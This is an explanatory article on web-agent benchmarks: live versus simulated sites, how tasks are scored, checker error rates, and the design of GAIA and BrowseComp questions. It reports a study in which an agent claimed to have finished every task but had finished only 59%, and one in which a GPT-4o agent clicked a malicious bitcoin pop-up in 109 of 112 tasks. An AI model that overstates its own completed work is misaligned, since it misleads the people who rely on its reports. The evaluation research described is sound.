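# Benchmarks that test web agents on live websites, and why they are harder to score than simulated sites

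## What web agent benchmarks test, and on which websites

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task by searching, reading or operating web pages over many steps. Researchers measure web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which ones an agent has completed. Some benchmarks use live websites, while others use copies of websites that the testers run on their own machines.

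One question in *GAIA*, a benchmark for general AI assistants (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), asks for the actual enrolment of a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. The agent has to find the trial on the website of the US National Institutes of Health and return the number listed there. A program then compares the agent's answer with the stored answer, 90.

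*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) sets a different sort of task, in which the agent must buy the least expensive red blanket in one category of an online shop. The shop looks real and uses product data from Amazon, but the testers host it themselves. The agent must open the category, tell from the pictures which blankets are red, pick the cheapest and complete the order. A program then checks the shop's latest order for the right product code and colour. On Amazon itself, each successful run of this task would be a real purchase.

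*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in terms that fit both tasks. At step *t*, the model *M* receives a context cₜ containing the instruction, the earlier pages and actions, and the current page oₜ. It chooses an action, aₜ = M(cₜ), such as a click, some typed words or a final answer. The environment *E*, meaning the browser and the websites behind it, returns the next page, oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ). The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or hits a step limit. The trajectory is the record of the pages seen, the actions taken and the final answer.

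The software around the model, called the harness, includes its prompt, tools, browser, memory and step limit. These settings can decide whether a task succeeds. He and colleagues allowed 15 steps and kept only the three most recent page observations in the model's context. Among the failures in a sample of 300 tasks, the largest group (44.4%) was runs that got stuck and used up their steps. They blame the trimmed context for some of the repeated mistakes. With the same model, a better memory or a higher step limit might have let some of these runs succeed.

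An answer stored with a task, like the 90 above, is called a reference answer. The success rate is the share of tasks marked as completed. It doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes, so an agent that answers correctly after fourteen steps gets the same credit as one that needs three.

### Where the pages come from

On a simulated site the tester controls *E* completely. VisualWebArena's three sites are the shop, a classifieds site with 65,955 listings and a forum with 31,464 posts. The shop and the forum come from an earlier benchmark, WebArena. All three run on open-source software of the kind that real websites use. The same action on the same state always produces the same page, and the tester can reset the sites before the next agent starts.

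Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress* that full replicas of modern websites are so hard to build that benchmarks using them can cover only a few sites. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) add in *WebForge* that replicas lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, so an agent can seem more robust on them than it would be on live sites. Their solution is to have AI agents generate simulated sites and add these nuisances.

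In a live-web benchmark, the agent uses public websites that the tester does not control. He et al. chose this setting because real users need current information, and accepted that the sites would have floating advertisements and constant updates. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose home page may show different products at each visit, so that the same sequence of clicks leads to a different page. In the notation above, *E* therefore depends on the date, and probably on the visitor's location too.

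Stored copies are a compromise between live and simulated sites, and some let the agent do more than others. The original Mind2Web benchmark saved portions of websites, and Xue and colleagues note that an agent there can only follow the path a human annotator took, since no other pages were saved. Newer methods save more. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 438 short tasks, such as choosing a date in a date picker, on web-archive copies that still respond to the agent's actions. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) records the traffic between browser and website and replays it, though it does this to train agents.

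For search tasks, the stored copy is usually a fixed corpus, a set of documents that replaces the live web so that every agent searches the same material. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one for BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. BrowseComp included answers but not the addresses of the pages that support them, so the team gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and had it search for the evidence. They dropped the questions for which o3 returned nothing usable or for which they could not download a cited page, which left 1,005. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the documents and searching for missing ones, after which 830 questions remained. To add distractors, the team split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to a Google search service and saved the results.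 The corpus holds 100,195 documents.

The fixed-corpus version leaves out a third of the original questions, and not at random. It keeps those whose evidence o3 or a patient student could find and whose pages a program could download, so it may well be somewhat easier than the original. Having only 100,195 documents to search may make it easier still. Other researchers have since used other corpora. *CORE* (2026) includes tests on 232 BrowseComp-derived questions with about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles from a November 2023 snapshot, and on BrowseComp-Plus questions with about 553 million general web documents. Published scores on "BrowseComp with a fixed corpus" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which corpus was used.

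### Finding a fact and operating a site

Live-web benchmarks also differ in what the agent has to do. In GAIA and BrowseComp, it has to find a fact by any route, and only the answer is scored. GAIA tests a mix of abilities, since a question may come with a spreadsheet or an image and may need arithmetic. Browsing is a large part of GAIA, but its questions require no action on a website beyond clicks. Mialon and colleagues left out uploading files, posting comments and booking meetings because they did not want to spam real sites.

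BrowseComp is narrower, but its searches are harder. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* describes agents that must sift through tens or even hundreds of websites for one short answer. According to *FALCA* (2026), the agent has to reword its queries repeatedly, combine evidence from several pages, and reject candidates that meet only some of the question's conditions.

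WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, the latter built by Xue and colleagues, test whether agents can operate websites. One WebVoyager task asks the agent to use Apple's website to find the nearest store to zip code 90038 where a customer can pick up a particular iPad cover. The agent has to find the product, open the pickup dialog, enter the zip code and read the result. In the published run, the result was the Apple Tower Theatre, but a different store could be correct on another day, depending on stock. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 on 136.

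The division is less firm in practice. Xue and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple agent that sends one query to Google, clicks on a result and looks for the answer there, without operating the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so roughly half of that benchmark can be passed as a fact-finding test. The same agent solved 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. To prevent this shortcut in their main experiment, they started every agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google Search.

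BrowseComp and VisualWebArena differ the most in what makes their tasks hard. In VisualWebArena, an agent can click, hover, type, press key combinations, scroll and switch between tabs. Every task depends on something visible on the page, and a quarter of the instructions include an image. The agent usually knows which site it needs, and the hard part is using it. In BrowseComp, the hard part is finding the right pages, which are easy enough to use. Chen and colleagues gave their agents no browser, only a search tool that returned the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of five documents at a time, and GPT-5 still answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. An agent limited to that tool can therefore do well on BrowseComp questions, though it could not complete a task that requires buying something on a website.

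For this reason, comparing scores across the two has no clear meaning. OpenAI's Deep Research system scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, according to figures that Yuan and colleagues collected, and the best agent that Koh and colleagues tested in 2024 scored 16.4% on VisualWebArena. Neither score predicts how that system would do on the other benchmark, and the gap between them does not show which system is the better web agent.

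### What "GAIA-Web" is

"GAIA-Web" is a subset of GAIA that researchers selected for their own use. It has no separate official release, although several papers report results on it as though it were its own benchmark. Mialon and colleagues released 466 GAIA questions at three levels of difficulty, publishing the answers to 166 and withholding the other 300.

The subset comes from He and colleagues, who selected 90 web-browsing questions from GAIA's levels 1 and 2 as a further test for their WebVoyager agent. They had the reference answers, so the questions presumably come from the 166 public ones. GAIA's questions don't specify a starting website, so they started the agent at Google Search.

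*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 90 questions as WebVoyager. It links to the question file in WebVoyager's code repository, and its best scores fit that total, since 30.7% at level 1 corresponds to 8 of 26 questions and 17.2% at level 2 to 11 of 64. Its agent, however, started at Bing instead of Google because of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. A second model, GPT-4o, also split each question into sub-tasks and worked out the final answer.

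Bai and colleagues list 87 tasks under "GAIA-Web" and credit them to the GAIA paper. The full set has 90 tasks, so they may have used the same file with three questions removed, perhaps because those questions no longer worked, but the count alone is not enough to confirm this.

Other subsets of GAIA are also in use and are easy to confuse. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard uses a public validation set of 165 questions. *KAIJU* (2026) removes 38 that need images or other media and keeps 127 "text-only" questions. *ReThinker* (2026) also reports results on text-only validation questions, but uses 103 of them, 12 at level 3. GAIA-Web has no level 3 questions, which alone makes an agent's score look better than it would on the whole benchmark. A GAIA percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many questions it covers and from which levels.

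### The main benchmarks side by side

The table uses one further term, model judge, for a language model that decides whether an answer or a trajectory counts as a success.

| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Source of pages | What the marker examines | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2023 | 812 | Simulated sites | Answer or final state of the site | Mainly a program |
| VisualWebArena | 2024 | 910 | Simulated sites | Answer or final state of the site | Program, with models for some checks |
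| GAIA | 2023 | 466 | Live web and attached files | Final answer | Program, by near-exact match |
| BrowseComp | 2025 | 1,266 | Live web | Final answer | Model judge with reference answer |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2025 | 830 | Fixed corpus | Final answer | Model judge with reference answer |
| WebVoyager | 2024 | 643 | Live web, 15 sites | Trajectory, including the answer | People, or a model judge |
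| Online-Mind2Web | 2025 | 300 | Live web, 136 sites | Actions and screenshots | People, or a model judge |

To score GAIA and BrowseComp, the two fact-finding benchmarks on the live web, a grader only has to compare the agent's final answer with a stored one. WebVoyager also stores an answer for every task, but He and colleagues label only 22.3% of these answers "golden", meaning complete and stable in the short term. The other tasks have many acceptable answers or an answer that may change, such as the price of a flight. When an agent has to operate a real site, a person or an automated judge must assess what it did there. A program can check the internal state of a simulated site, but testers don't have that access to live sites such as Apple's or Amazon's.

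If an agent scores 60% on a live-web benchmark in March and 64% in June, the model may have improved, but the websites may also have become easier to use, or the search engine may have started to rank a helpful page higher. Chance also affects scores. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats each GAIA question as having a probability of success, because live search results and long chains of reasoning can make the same agent right on one run and wrong on the next.

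Chen and colleagues showed how much the search engine can affect an agent's score. They replaced a traditional keyword search tool with a newer one based on a language model, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. They could attribute these gains to the search tool because they kept the questions, documents and model the same. On the live web, the search engine, the pages and often the model all change between tests, and the tester sees only their combined effect on the score. Anyone running such a test or judging a published score therefore needs to know how much of the result comes from the agent and how much from the state of the web that day.

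## How a simulated site makes success checkable

When testers host a website themselves, they know what it contains before the agent starts and can read its database after the agent finishes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, used this to score tasks by their results. They hosted working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-like forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a shop's administration pages, as well as a map and an offline English Wikipedia. The shop lists about 90,000 products and the forum holds 127,390 posts. They avoided live websites because CAPTCHAs, edited content and changed settings hinder fair comparison of agents tested at different times.

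### A known starting point

Zhou and colleagues distribute each site as a Docker image, a package that holds the site's code, its database and the other software it needs. A tester starts a copy of the site from the image, lets the agent use it, then deletes that copy and starts another. Replacing the copy takes between a few seconds and a minute, and it undoes every purchase, post and deletion the agent made.

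The image also fixes which user the agent acts for. On the shopping site, a stored cookie logs the agent in as a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so the question of when this customer last bought shampoo always has the same answer. To ask the same question on Amazon, a tester would need an account with a real purchase history and would have to stop agents in earlier tests from adding to it.

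Frozen data also make more exact tasks possible. In one task from *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the agent must find the fastest economy flight from New York to Los Angeles on 15 June 2026 and, if several tie, take the first one listed. This rule picks out a single flight because every agent sees the same list. On a live flight search, the list could change between two agents' runs or during one.

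The reset only helps if testers use it. Zhou and colleagues consider it unnecessary for tasks that only require reading information. According to Kerboua and colleagues, WebArena and VisualWebArena keep an agent's changes from one task to the next. A blanket bought in one task could still be the latest order when a later task asks about the customer's purchases. Agents also buy and delete different things, so the later tasks would differ from one agent to another. WebArena-Pro starts a fresh copy of the site before each of its 300 tasks.

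### What the checks examine

Let *s* be the state of the website at the end of a run, including its database, and *â* the agent's final answer. Koh and colleagues define the reward for a VisualWebArena task as a function *r*(*s*, *â*) that equals 1 if the agent achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. A task can have several checks, c₁ to cₙ, each of which also gives 0 or 1. The reward is in effect their product:

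*r*(*s*, *â*) = c₁(*s*, *â*) × c₂(*s*, *â*) × … × cₙ(*s*, *â*)

One failed check therefore makes the whole task a failure. In WebArena, the function can also examine earlier states of the run.

Task writers build each reward function from a small set of checks. VisualWebArena adds checks based on forbidden phrases, visual questions and image similarity.

| Check | Passes when | Example |
|---|---|---|
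| Exact match | The answer is identical to the reference answer | The customer with the most cancellations is "Samantha Jones" |
| Required phrases | The text contains every listed phrase | A customer's name and email address, found from a phone number |
| Forbidden phrases | The text contains none of the listed phrases | A list of prices that must not include 1.50 or 2.00 |
| Fuzzy match | A language model finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer | Walking takes 2h58min and driving 21min, in any wording |
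| Final URL | The browser ends at the right address | GitLab's list of merge requests assigned to the user |
| Page or database program | A program finds the required content on the site | A new post in the "nyc" forum that contains "a car in NYC" |
| Visual question | A vision model gives the expected answer about an image on the page | "Is this shirt green?" |
| Image similarity | An image on the page is close enough to a stored one | Posting supplied pictures in the most related forums |

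Exact match is the strictest text check and suits answers with only one sensible form. Checking for required phrases allows any wording around them, but lets through answers that contain too much. An agent could pass by listing every customer's email address, and a plain text search for "1.99" would also match "$11.99". Forbidden phrases can catch some of these answers if the task writer anticipates them.

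For fuzzy match, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question and the reference answer, and asked it to label the agent's answer correct, incorrect or partially correct. Only "correct" earns the point. They judged 40 of the answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 39. The answer is a date or a length of time in 49 of the 82 tasks that use this check, and GPT-4 made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of those two kinds. There is less evidence that GPT-4 is reliable on the other 33 tasks, where the answers vary in more than format.

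A page or database program first uses a locator to retrieve the relevant content, through a database query, a request to the site's programming interface or a short script that picks out part of a page. It then applies one of the text checks to that content. For the "nyc" post in the table, the program finds the address of the user's latest post, confirms that the address belongs to the right forum, opens the page and searches the text for the required words, regardless of the steps the agent took to create the post.

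Koh and colleagues needed the visual checks because some tasks have too many correct outcomes to list. Dozens of products might satisfy a request for a green hoodie under $10, so they use a vision model, BLIP-2, to check the picture of whatever the agent bought. For other tasks, a program computes a standard index of how similar two pictures are and compares it with a threshold. However, any mistake BLIP-2 makes can make the score wrong.

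Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish. In WebArena, the expected answer to these is "N/A". VisualWebArena has 46 such tasks, where the agent must also give a reason, which a language model compares with the stored one. Crediting agents for giving up makes scores sensitive to the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised 77.78% of the impossible tasks but also rejected 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, it recognised only 44.44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

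### One shopping task from reset to score

One VisualWebArena task shows a picture of a man in a green polo shirt, with the instruction "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." The run and its marking go as follows:

1. The tester restarts the shop from its original image, which returns the wish list to its starting contents.
2. The agent opens the shop, already logged in. It has to recognise the garment, search for something similar, choose a product from the pictures and click the button that adds it to the wish list.
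3. The agent ends the run. The instruction asks for no information, so the marking depends only on the state of the shop.
4. A program opens the shop's wish-list page and uses a locator to extract the product picture.
5. BLIP-2 receives the picture with two questions, whether it shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. Both answers must be yes.

A green polo shirt of any brand on the wish list gives *r* = 1 × 1 = 1, and a blue one gives 1 × 0 = 0. A correct shirt that the agent put in the shopping cart by mistake also scores 0, because the wish-list page would not show it. One of the students Koh and colleagues tested made this mistake on a similar task. Resetting the site between runs matters because an agent that did nothing might pass if a previous agent's green polo shirt were still on the list.

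On Amazon, some of this would still work. The tester could log in to the account, open its wish list and show the pictures to BLIP-2, and the two questions would remain valid however much the catalogue changed. The other parts would be harder to keep:

- **The reset.** The tester could empty the wish list by hand, but could not restore the catalogue, the search ranking or the recommendations to what the previous agent saw.
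- **The locator.** It relies on a page address and a style label from the copy's own software. A real shop uses different ones and can change them in any redesign, after which the program would find no picture and fail a correct run.
- **Fixed products.** The red blanket task described earlier requires one particular product code. On the real site, that check would go wrong as soon as another red blanket became cheaper or the stored one sold out.
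- **Database queries.** Without access to Amazon's database, testers can check only what the site displays to an ordinary customer.
- **Changes to public pages.** Another task tells the agent to change the price of the user's white car to $25,000 on the classifieds site. On a real marketplace, the tester would have to advertise a car, and buyers might respond to it.

Checking a text answer needs no access to the site, so this method transfers most easily to live sites. It fails only when the right answer changes.

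### Comparing stored states and logging events

The checks above look for particular content at the end of a run. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the site's stored state before and after the run. It has 112 tasks on 11 imitations of well-known services, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. In one task, the agent must book 12 to 14 December at the place where the user last stayed in London, then message the landlord and mention the previous stay. A program finds the differences between the two states and checks them against a list of expected values, all of which must match exactly.

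The sites in REAL keep their state in the browser's own storage, which lets many testers share the same public copy without affecting one another. Opening a "clear" address wipes a session. Prices, availability and the date are fixed. For tasks that ask for information, a model marks the answer against written criteria. Tasks that combine an action with a question must pass tests of both the action and the answer.

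Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) object in *WebPageBench* that a final state does not show how the agent produced it. They wrote six mock sites, including a grocery service, a railway ticket office and a hotel search, that log an event whenever something meaningful happens. For example, putting a product in the basket logs the product's identifier and the quantity. Each task's conditions are the events it requires, and a program searches the log for them. The 152 tasks have 521 conditions, an average of 3.4 per task.

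Under the matching rules, text must match exactly or fit a pattern, and numbers can be tested with a comparison such as "at least". The order of events normally doesn't matter. For quantities, the program uses the last event, so an agent that adds two cartons of milk and then a third fails a task that asks for two. An agent passes a task only if the log satisfies every condition. In one railway task, an agent that chooses the wrong fare satisfies six of the seven conditions but scores 0. Most conditions only require that a matching event occurred, so an agent that also buys something unwanted might still pass unless the task writer has ruled that out.

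Emelyanov and colleagues separately record whether the agent reported finishing. In one configuration, the agent reported finishing every task, but according to the log it had finished only 59% of them. Scoring the agent by its own reports would have overstated its success rate by 41 percentage points.

Event logs also let designers change a site's look without rewriting the checks. The hotel site can offer a pop-up calendar or a field for typing the date, and both log the same event. Emelyanov and colleagues made 87 variants of 25 tasks this way, although their published scores do not yet separate the variants from the originals. Their sites follow the real calendar and booking pages reject past dates, so before each run a program moves every date in the task's instruction and conditions forward by the same number of days.

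### How often simulated scoring is wrong

A checker with access to the site's state can still mark a run wrongly. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review runs that an automatic checker had marked as failures on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. In each of the four settings in which they tested GPT-5.5, the checker had missed between 9 and 14 real successes, which lowered the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Some answers were correct but in the wrong format. In other runs, the final rule did not detect a correct change to the site, or the agent reached a valid result but ended the run in a way the checker did not accept. AgentRewardBench, an earlier study that they cite, also found that rule-based checks under-report success.

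Errors of this size can distort comparisons. In the setting without written guidance, the checker credited GPT-5.5 with 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and 43 when it had 25, which suggested that the extra steps made it worse. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so almost all of the apparent six-task loss came from checker errors.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the score. Checkers also pass some runs they should fail. *Environment Maps* (2026) compares task-specific checkers in WebArena's style with stricter ones, and reports that the task-specific checkers passed some runs despite formatting errors or invented information. The true success rate could therefore be a little below the corrected figures, though neither study measured both kinds of error on the same runs.

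*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, keeping the websites but revising the task descriptions and marking. Some instructions had been too vague to mark reliably. One asked, "What are the main criticisms of this product?" and told the agent to extract the relevant sentences. ServiceNow, which maintains the revised benchmark, gives the new version in its documentation (*Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*): "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product." A program can mark this without error, but the task is easier because the agent no longer has to decide what counts as a main criticism.

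The auditors also reviewed every reference answer and replaced phrase searches with comparisons suited to each type of data. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the agent must return its answer in fixed fields, and a program converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. When the agent can't complete a task, it must choose a specific reason, such as missing permission or no matching item, instead of answering "N/A".

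To check actions, the program reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the site. The record can show that the agent sent a change to the site, and testers can use it to rescore the agent later without running the site. The agent must also state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated. This catches a false pass in the original benchmark, where an agent asked to retrieve data could succeed just by reaching the right page.

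El hattami and colleagues report about 11% fewer false negatives, meaning successful runs marked as failures, for the one baseline agent they tested. This is a reduction in only one type of error, so the agent's success rate did not necessarily rise by 11 points. Other agents may also make different formatting mistakes. The results of Gan and colleagues better indicate how far a score can move, although they cover fewer tasks.

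The revised benchmark's paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* (2026) lists 258, so two scores on "WebArena-Verified Hard" may cover different tasks. Researchers also need to obtain copies of the sites before they can host them. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluates only 789 of the 812 tasks because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 require.

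Researchers disagree about whether models should be used in scoring at all. ServiceNow removed model judges so that the same run always gets the same score. In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues brought one back as a last resort. When the expected result is unambiguous, a program alone decides. For other criteria, the program first checks the site's database or the answer, then the addresses visited and actions taken. If neither check passes, a model judge reads the trajectory and can still accept it. This allows correct solutions that the task writer did not foresee to pass, but it also gives a wrong solution several chances, because passing any one check is enough. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) also preferred REAL's model judge to its comparison of stored states, which they considered less accurate.

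Someone choosing a benchmark can reasonably use a program to score every task that has a definite result, and review a sample of both passes and failures by hand. The WebArena-Lite audit suggests that a five-point gap between two agents could come entirely from the checker.

### The price in realism

Even the newer simulated benchmarks cover few sites, with 11 in REAL and 20 in WebArena-Pro. Storage also limits what a benchmark can include. The original GitLab copy takes up more than 100 GB, and Zhou and colleagues restricted their map to the northeastern United States to save space. The imitations are also partial. Kerboua and colleagues modelled their sites on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, but reproduced typical workflows rather than every feature.

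Garg and colleagues deliberately gave up some realism by removing CAPTCHAs and logging the agent in beforehand, since a CAPTCHA or a login page could end a run before the task began. REAL has settings that add the network delays and errors usually missing from simulated sites, but testers have to switch them on.

Kara, Faisal and Nath measured how such failures affect agents. Their tool, WAREX, sits between the agent and the website and alters some of the traffic, so it works with existing benchmarks without changing their code. To simulate a network error, it delays a page by ten seconds and shows an error page instead. To simulate a server error, it returns the standard code for an internal fault. In both cases a person would probably reload the page. They tested three GPT-4o-based agents on 660 WebArena tasks and every task in REAL and WebVoyager.

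| Benchmark | No added failure | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Network errors cut successes by at least 70% on every benchmark. On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2, which suggests the agent often gave up soon after seeing the error page. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors because its harness sent it to Google when a page failed, and it could continue from there.

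Kara and colleagues then added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. On WebArena, success rose to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors, still below the original 12.4%. On WebVoyager, it returned to 41% in both cases. On REAL, success with network errors fell slightly to 3.6% despite the instruction. Much of the drop on WebVoyager therefore came from the lack of this instruction in the prompt, while agents on the simulated sites had difficulties that it did not solve.

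The experiment shows that an agent's score on a stable copy can hide a serious weakness, and that part of the weakness may lie in the harness. These figures do not measure the usual gap between simulated and live scores, because Kara and colleagues inserted the failures deliberately, and a real site may not fail at all during a test. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which may recover more often.

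Scripts are the code that makes buttons and menus work. Delaying five of them per task made almost no difference on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts. Each delay did more harm on the simulated sites because they load fewer scripts.

Kara and colleagues also added a malicious pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. The GPT-4o agent clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks. Training may reduce some of these weaknesses. In a later version of the work, Kara and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on runs in which an agent recovered from a failure, and the model's rate of recovery from errors rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

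## Writing and marking questions that have one short answer

Testers cannot read the databases of live websites, so the answer to each question in GAIA and BrowseComp is just a name, a number or a few words, and should stay the same for years. Short answers are quick to mark, but the mark depends entirely on the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, or if a second answer fits the question equally well, an agent that answers correctly can score zero.

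### Writing a GAIA question

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. The work on each question followed these steps:

1. The writer chooses a source that is unlikely to disappear soon, such as Wikipedia, and often combines several sources for a harder question. Some questions need no website, because an attached file or the question itself contains everything.
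2. The writer asks for something whose answer will not change and does not already appear online in plain text. If the page may change, the question should name a version or a date.
3. The writer checks the site's robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the parts that automated visitors should stay out of. A browser can ignore this file, but Mialon and colleagues chose to respect it and later added the check to their instructions.
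4. Two new annotators answer the question independently.
5. If all three answers agree, the question stays. If they differ for any reason other than a slip, the team repairs the question or drops it.

The writer also records the route to the answer. The route for the clinical-trial question described earlier has eight steps, from a Google search to the enrolment figure in the trial's record, and took eight minutes.

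The annotators checked 623 questions, and 68% were good as written. This fell from 75% at level 1 to 47% at level 3, so more than half of the hardest questions either had a flaw or were too hard for the people checking them. Mialon and colleagues say that disagreements generally needed only a simple fix. However, if all 466 released questions came from these 623, the team repaired only about 40 and dropped about 157. They estimate that writing, checking and repairing took two hours of annotator time per question, which comes to more than 900 hours for the released set.

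GAIA's human success rate of 92% comes from the same check. It is the percentage of the new annotators' answers to valid questions that were correct. A question counts as valid if both annotators reached the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a mistake. The 92% therefore excludes questions that both annotators got wrong. It also implies that one of the two made a mistake on about one valid question in six.

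### What the qualifying phrases do

One sample question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts. The agent has to identify the smaller one and find which group of NASA astronauts that person belonged to. It must then work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was. The stored answer is "White; 5876", for Ed White, who flew once, in 1965, for just over four days.

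| Part of the question | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The date of the picture | NASA posts a new picture every day, so agents tested on different days would start from different pictures |
| One astronaut appears "much smaller" | The agent could not tell which of the two the question means |
| "As of August 2023" | A later flight or a corrected record could change the totals |
| Leave out astronauts who spent no time in space | Elliot See, who belonged to White's group and died before his first flight, would win with zero minutes |
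| "Rounded to the nearest minute" | One agent might add seconds and another might round down |
| Last name, semicolon, number of minutes | A correct answer in another layout might not match the stored text |

Other questions use the same techniques. One about ice cream refers to the federal butterfat standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020", because editors may have changed the article since then. In the clinical-trial question, the word "actual" rules out the estimated enrolment that researchers register before a trial is complete.

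Some questions leave more room for the correct answer to change. *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (Cai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes one about which countries had gross savings above 35% of GDP in every year from 2001 to 2010, according to the World Bank. The question specifies the years but not the version of the data, and statisticians revise old figures. A revision that moved a listed country from 35.1% to 34.9% in a single year would remove it from the correct answer.

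Mialon and colleagues accept that some ambiguities remain and that all this detail makes some questions sound unnatural. A real user would ask something vaguer, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. Mialon and colleagues left such requests out because the replies are hard to mark objectively.

### BrowseComp starts from the answer

Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) explain in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* that BrowseComp's question writers work backwards from the answer. A writer first picks a person, place or thing, then chooses several properties that together should identify it, and asks for the thing that has them all. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement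 for more than three decades.

Anyone who has the title can check it by reading a few biographies, but finding it could require searching the casts of hundreds of series. The writers also made sure that their questions were hard by checking that another person couldn't answer them within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't answer them either.

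The weakness of this method is easiest to see with sets. Let C₁ be everything that satisfies the first clue, C₂ everything that satisfies the second, and so on up to Cₘ, and let *t* be the stored answer. The writer knows that *t* belongs to every set. For the question to have only one answer, nothing else may belong to all of them:

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₘ = {*t*}

Checking that *t* fits takes about *m* lookups, but checking that it is the only answer can require examining every other candidate in at least one of the sets.

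Sometimes this is practical. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generate questions of this kind to train search agents. Their example gives three clues that lead to the actors Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, and asks for the release year of the film in which all three appear. Any two of them share several films from different years, but only *The Dark Knight Rises*, from 2012, features all three. A writer can confirm this by comparing the three filmographies. The television question can't be checked this way because there is no ready list of every 1990s series with an actor born in Tennessee.

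Chen, Yuan and colleagues also have a second AI agent look for rival answers before it sees the stored answer. They still claim only that no rival exists among the candidates they inspected.

BrowseComp's difficulty tests do not solve this problem and may make it worse by favoring questions whose stored answers are wrong. GAIA keeps a question when new people independently reach the stored answer, whereas BrowseComp keeps one when a new person and several models fail to reach it. A question with a wrong stored answer would easily pass BrowseComp's test, because every correct reply would be marked wrong.

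Later work has confirmed that the stored answers usually fit. For BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed-corpus version described earlier, Chen, Ma and colleagues had annotators mark the passage that supported each clue. They then gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, and it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. Annotators reviewed the rest and found that the documents supported the stored answers. *RIVO* (2026) extends the same corpus and likewise keeps only questions whose path from the evidence to the answer people have verified. A verified path shows that *t* belongs to every set, but it doesn't rule out other candidates whose pages nobody opened.

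### How many reference answers are wrong or ambiguous

Chen, Yuan and colleagues list eight problem cases they found while marking their own agents on BrowseComp. In two, the reference answer misspells a name, such as "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. In five, the agent gave the same answer in another form, such as the fuller name of a building.

In the remaining case, the question is truly ambiguous. It asks for an actor born in the 1950s who went to a school founded in the 1940s, married between 1975 and 1985, and had two children as of 2023. The only other clues are that the actor's father was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s. The stored answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor, but the American actor Matthew Modine also fits if an acting studio founded in 1949 counts as a school. Clues this broad may well fit other actors too.

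These eight cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because they come from checking one team's results. That check would have missed a flawed question if every agent tested gave the stored answer, or if none found a plausible alternative. The team also had an interest in the outcome, because it counted all eight replies as correct in its own scores, though together they account for only about 0.6 percentage points.

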